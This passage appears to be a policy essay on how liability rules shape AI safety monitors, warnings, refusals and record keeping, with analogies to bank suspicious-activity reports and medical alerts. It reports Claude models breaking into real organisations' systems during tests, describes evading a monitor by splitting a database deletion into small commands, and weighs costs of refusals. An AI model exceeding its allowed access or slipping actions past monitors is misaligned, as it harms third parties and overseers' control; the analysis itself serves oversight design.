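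Legislators have not settled on one rule. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, in discrimination suits over decisions that such systems materially influenced. An injured person in Colorado may therefore need evidence about both companies. Someone suing under the EU's new Product Liability Directive can instead choose whichever liable company has better records or more money.

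## How blame rules change later warnings

The developer, the company and its engineers will all adjust to the rule that decides who pays for the lost database. If the developer is protected when someone ignores a warning, its next monitor will probably warn more often. If stored flags count against the developer, it may store fewer of them. A rule that divides the blame fairly for one accident can therefore make another accident more likely.

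### When a warning is worth giving

A monitor's designers have to choose how probable a danger must be before the monitor interrupts someone. Call that probability p, the cost of a false alarm c and the cost of a missed danger L. Assume for now that people heed every warning. Staying silent then costs p × L on average, and warning costs (1 − p) × c, so a warning is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × c

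which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L)

With the figures used earlier, a false alarm costs $20 of an engineer's time and a miss costs the $50,000 database. The monitor should therefore warn whenever the chance of danger is above 20 / 50,020, which is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

The developer has different costs. Suppose a warning clears it of liability, so it pays the $50,000 only if the monitor gave no warning. The engineer's employer pays for most of the time lost to false alarms, and the developer loses perhaps $1 each time through annoyed customers. The developer's threshold for warning is therefore 1 / 50,001, or about 0.002%, twenty times lower. Every warning between the two thresholds saves the developer money on average but costs everyone together more than it is worth.

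Making warnings less protective reduces over-warning surprisingly little. If a court would still put 40% of the loss on a developer that had warned, a warning saves the developer $30,000 instead of $50,000, and its threshold for warning rises only to 0.0033%. To raise the threshold to 0.04%, a warning would have to save the developer no more than $2,500, or 5% of the loss. Making the developer bear the full $20 for each false alarm would have the same effect. The developer over-warns mostly because somebody else pays for false alarms, and liability for accidents doesn't change that.

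Developers who remain liable even after giving a warning have a reason to make warnings clear and rare enough that people read them, because a warning helps these developers only if somebody acts on it. If the warning itself clears a developer of liability, the developer benefits just as much when nobody reads it.

### Limited attention

People don't heed every warning, and each new warning makes them respond less to the others. The best threshold for everyone is therefore higher than 0.04%.

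How likely a warning must be to be right before it is worth showing depends on how much attention people have to spare. Suppose engineers can check K warnings a month and can't tell beforehand which ones deserve it. The system shows them W warnings, more than they can check, and D of these are right. On average, they will catch K × D / W dangers. Adding one more warning, with probability p of being right, changes this to K × (D + p) / (W + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than D / W, the share of existing warnings that are right.

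For Claude Code's full monitoring system, that average was 9.4% under the earlier assumptions. Engineers with time for 441 checks a month could investigate all of its blocks and catch 41 or 42 dangers. If the company instead shows them the fast filter's 8,540 flags, they can check only one in 19 and will catch two or three dangers.

Real attention is more flexible than this, since engineers can skip trivial warnings and read the ones that mention deletions. If they do, a few more trivial warnings do little harm. The right threshold probably lies between 0.04% and the average predictive value, and a company would have to measure how its own staff respond to warnings to find it.

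### Banks that cry wolf

American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses an economic model to examine what happens when the government fines banks for failing to file reports but never for filing unnecessary ones. Unnecessary reports also harm the people named in them, such as Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate whom a bank once wrongly reported.

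In the model, a bank that checks a transaction gets a high or low signal, which is usually right, and then decides whether to report the transaction. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns mainly from the fact that the bank reported at all.

Suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A high signal raises the probability of laundering to 8.3%, and a low one reduces it to 0.11%. If the bank reports only transactions with high signals, a reported transaction is about eight times as likely as the average one to be laundering. If it reports every transaction, a reported one is still only 1% likely to be laundering, so investigators learn nothing from the reports.

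The size of the fine determines which of these happens. If a report costs the bank $100 and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering by itself, the bank will report high signals once the fine exceeds $12,000, and low signals as well once it exceeds about $892,000. These figures leave out the cost of checking. As fines grow, prosecutions therefore first rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder, so banks already run a greater risk of a fine.

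The American figures fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 the agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not a transaction was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities also affect how many cases they bring, and nobody can measure precisely how much laundering took place.

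Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is probably because inspectors can examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for a missed crime punishes only the failure to report. A regulator that examines how a developer sets its monitor's threshold might similarly get better warnings than a court that sees only the accidents.

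### Drug labels and medical alerts

Takáts suggests that product warnings have the same problem, since a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary one has no obvious victim. Drug labels are the usual example. In 2011 Jon Duke and colleagues found that American labels listed an average of about 70 side effects per drug. According to Psychiatric News, they also wanted to know whether 2006 government guidelines had discouraged "exhaustive lists". Duke concluded that overload was still normal and blamed much of it on manufacturers trying to protect themselves from lawsuits. The UCSF School of Pharmacy reports that two pharmacists responded by calling for side effects to be ranked by importance.

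At a National Academies workshop, a speaker described a fear of liability for leaving even theoretical drug interactions off drug labels. That fear is only one reason labels are long. A drug that millions of people take will have many genuine side effects, and although manufacturers draft the labels, the Food and Drug Administration decides on the final text.

Sellers of prescription software appear to have the same fear. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, write that vendors sharply limit customers' ability to change alerts because they fear being held liable if someone removes a warning that could have prevented harm. Their legal analysis suggests that vendors could offer fewer and better-targeted alerts without much risk of litigation. If so, vendors are limiting changes because they overestimate their legal risk.

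The extra alerts protect the vendor partly by moving legal risk to its customers' doctors. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) point out in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that a doctor who ignores or switches off alerts may be easier to sue. A year later, Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) wrote in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that the market had still not solved the problem.

This shows that people in the industry believe lawsuits keep useless alerts switched on, but nobody seems to have measured how many alerts stay on for that reason. Vendors may also cite liability when the real obstacle is the cost of maintaining different settings for every hospital. The Dutch intensive care units that limited their alerts to the riskiest drug combinations show that hospitals can reduce alerts when they want to.

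### Are AI companies over-warning?

Developers of coding agents have so far faced the opposite pressure, to interrupt users less. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a monitor, partly because users had stopped reading them. Customers who pay for speed dislike interruptions, so a false alarm probably costs the developer much more than $1.

Over-warning is more likely where missing a danger can lead to a death and a false alarm harms a stranger, as with reports to the police. In 2025, OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account under a rule it has since loosened. Shankar (2026) reports that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will alert the authorities.

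In a letter after the shooting, an OpenAI vice-president wrote that the company had already changed its criteria "several months ago" on expert advice, according to Global News. That timing doesn't support the idea that the change was a reaction to blame.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has over 900 million weekly users, so this is a low rate, about one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals were justified, so outsiders can't tell whether the number has risen or how sound the referrals are. OpenAI plans to publish a first safety report in early 2027.

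The law could still leave AI companies with the same problem as banks. Geist (2026), writing about the pressure on OpenAI after the shooting, warns that liability for failing to report private conversations would carry its own risks. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI, and the remark was convenient for the company, but the harm it describes is real. If courts punish only missed reports, nobody at OpenAI will bear the harm from frequent referrals.

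The same tradeoff applies to refusals. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians will lose some useful answers, and that loss will not appear in any log of lawsuits. The restriction may still be right, since preventing even a few attacks would outweigh inconveniencing many historians, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge this.

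### Keeping dangers off the record

A developer can also respond to blame by recording less. Of the 377 flagged messages in the Raine case, only 23 scored above 90%. If OpenAI's system had stored only those, Adam Raine's parents would have had 23 flags to show a jury, but their son would have been in the same danger. A flag that nobody acts on is the worst kind of record for a developer, and raising the threshold to eliminate such flags is cheaper than hiring people to read them.

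#### Silenced alarms

People also silence alarms for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". The sensors still sent signals to the control room, but the alarm would not sound automatically. Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night. The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that the setting kept the alarm from sounding for minor problems.

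An AI monitor can log flags without showing them to anyone. This avoids interrupting staff, but the record then looks as if they ignored a warning.

#### Legal privilege

In the United States, confidential communications with a lawyer and documents prepared for a lawsuit are generally protected from disclosure. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the experts who investigate an accident.

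The protection has limits. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank tried to withhold a report on the breach by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered it to hand the report over because Mandiant already had a contract for such work and the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators.

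A company may respond to this ruling by sharing and writing less. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers sometimes tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a report at all. The company's own engineers then don't learn how to prevent the next attack.

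Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts or ordinary business records. If a company routinely logs every override, it can't make the log secret by sending a copy to its lawyer. But it may be able to withhold its own explanation of the accident, such as a memo concluding that the agent's permissions were too broad.

#### Edited reports

Amazon's retail outages of March 2026 show how hard it is to interpret an edit. Fortune (2026) describes four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Before a meeting, someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal document. The reference concerned a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Nolan, CNBC and the Financial Times saw documents that had contained it.

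Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool, with a cause unrelated to AI. If that is right, the deletion may simply have corrected a draft. But Amazon was describing a few outages within one week, while the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months, so both could be accurate. Amazon's reply also doesn't mention the deletion, or explain who made it and why.

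Nobody has reported that Amazon changed a log. But people who had only the final version at the meeting would have had less reason to ask about AI tools. Companies need to correct drafts, and a rule that treated every edit as a cover-up would stop employees from writing down early suspicions. A better rule would require companies to keep earlier versions of incident reports and record who removed a suspected cause, with a sentence explaining why.

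#### Withheld records

OpenAI has kept its Tumbler Ridge records but resisted handing them over. British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Withholding the records delays access for the families and the public, but it does less lasting damage than deleting them, because a court can still order disclosure.

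### The FTC's demands for safety records

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is collecting records of AI safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and individuals at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

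One of Anthropic's incidents shows why these demands could discourage record keeping. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests that the models had been told were simulations. Anthropic discovered the break-ins about three months later, when it reviewed its own transcripts after a competitor had disclosed a problem. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Without the transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered, and Anthropic would have had less to explain to the FTC. A company that notices this may decide to delete its test transcripts after a week.

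For companies already under investigation, though, the demands effectively require them to preserve records. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, even if the investigation has not formally begun. The FTC can also require written answers, so it can still question a company that has no records.

The agency's focus on marketing gives companies another reason to keep records. The agency expects a firm to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products before making them. A developer that advertises that its monitor catches most dangerous actions needs test results to support the claim. The developer could avoid this requirement by making vaguer claims, but a business customer choosing between two agents may prefer the one advertised with figures.

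The FTC has no general rule that AI developers must log blocks, flags or refusals, so it can't easily punish a company for not keeping them. Its demands probably protect existing records more than they encourage new ones. The longer-term effect will depend on how it treats companies that found and disclosed their own failures. If they fare worse than companies that never looked for failures, others will stop looking. If the FTC settles with a company, it can also require record keeping and outside assessments for years, as it has often done in privacy cases.

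### Defensive obedience

Reviewers respond to blame too. When a doctor overrides an alert and the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyer can easily use the software's log to question the doctor. John Davenport, a doctor and lawyer quoted in *Did you override an EMR's alert?*, tells colleagues to be ready to answer "Isn't it true that your computer record warned you" about the drug. AMA's *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue* adds that the software can record what doctors don't click and how long they stay on a page. When a doctor obeys a wrong alert and the patient goes without a useful drug, the lawyer has no comparable log entry to use.

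Suppose an engineer investigates a block and concludes that the action has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Obeying the block would delay a project and cost the company $200. A bad override would cost the company $50,000, so overriding has an expected cost of $50, and the company should want the override. But if a bad override would also cost the engineer a job worth $100,000 to them, overriding has an expected personal cost of $100 while obeying costs them nothing, so a sensible engineer obeys the block.

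This engineer also has no reason to investigate. Obeying the full system's roughly 400 false blocks, at $200 each, would cost the company about $80,000, while checking all 441 blocks would cost $8,800. The company would also lose most of the benefit of having a person review blocks, since stopping every blocked action doesn't require a reviewer.

Fear of blame doesn't always make people obey warnings. Doctors override most drug alerts even though the software logs every click. A doctor who obeyed every alert could hardly treat anyone, and the patient who needs the drug is in front of them. People are more likely to obey a warning to avoid blame when nobody sees the harm this does. A loan officer who follows a wrong high-risk rating never learns that the rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. A radiologist who knows that jurors are harsher on doctors who disagree with a correct AI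 flag may report everything the AI flags, which sends healthy patients for further tests.

Reviewers can also avoid overrides by working around the monitor. If the monitor lets small deletions through, a reviewer who doesn't want overrides on their record could have the agent delete a database one table at a time. The log would then show no override and no block. Money launderers use a similar method when they split large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold for banks. A company that counts overrides when it evaluates staff should expect the number to fall, whether or not the work becomes safer.

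### Comparing the remedies

No remedy fixes all of these incentives, and each creates new opportunities for gaming:

| Remedy | Who gains most | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory logging | Injured people, and careful users who need proof | Record only the required fields, or send risky work through a tool outside the rule |
| Penalties for missing records | Injured people, and companies that keep good logs | Never create the record, or bury it in a huge disclosure |
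| Published predictive values | Users, and courts judging an override | Flag only obvious dangers, or count borderline cases as correct flags |
| Limits on warning volume | Users and reviewers | Combine several dangers in one prompt, or drop warnings about rare but severe harms |
| Protection for prompt reports | Employees, and colleagues who face the same danger | Report everything to get immunity, or report only when discovery is near |
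| Review of random overrides | Careful reviewers, and companies that want to know what their monitor is worth | Choose a flattering sample, or avoid overrides by splitting commands |

The first two remedies, a duty to log and a penalty for missing records, depend on each other. Companies have little reason to log if they lose nothing by not doing so, and a penalty only for lost records rewards companies that never kept any. Courts can already draw conclusions from some missing evidence, but they can treat the absence of a log as a fault in itself only if the law requires one. The duty should also cover the text and timing of warnings.

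Developers can raise a monitor's predictive value, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, by making the monitor worse. Suppose a test includes 50 dangerous actions, and the monitor flags only the ten most obvious, along with ten harmless actions. Its predictive value is 50%, far above the 9.4% estimated for Claude Code's full system, but it misses 80% of the dangerous actions. Developers should therefore have to publish the miss rate as well, and give both figures separately for actions such as deletions. An outsider should decide which actions in the test count as dangerous.

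A fixed limit on warnings is crude because a company that moves live databases needs more of them than one that edits websites. A fee per warning would be more flexible. Takáts proposes charging banks for each report and returning the money to the industry, so that the fee changes behaviour without raising the industry's overall costs. In the earlier example, a fee of $19 per warning would raise the developer's cost of a false alarm from $1 to $20 and its threshold for warning from 0.002% to 0.04%. No AI regulator charges such a fee, but a large customer could write a credit for false blocks into its contract. The developer must still be liable for missed dangers, since otherwise it could minimise its costs by never warning.

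Protection for people who report their mistakes has worked in aviation, and Takáts suggests a similar safe harbour for banks with a good reporting record. A safe harbour for AI should protect an engineer for promptly reporting a bad override, but it should not cover the override log itself. If reporting also gave companies immunity, they could report every override and leave the regulator to find the serious ones.

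Reviewing a random sample of both overridden and obeyed blocks deals most directly with defensive obedience. An engineer who obeys every wrong block looks cautious in an override log, but this review would show the mistakes. Checking 50 blocks at $20 each would cost $1,000. If five were right, the monitor's true predictive value would probably be between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but a court could still conclude from it that most blocks were false.

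The company should let software draw the sample and should include some actions that the monitor almost blocked, to expose anyone splitting commands. It also has to protect engineers whose overrides were reasonable but ended badly. If it punishes them, other engineers will conclude that only the outcome matters and go back to obeying every block.
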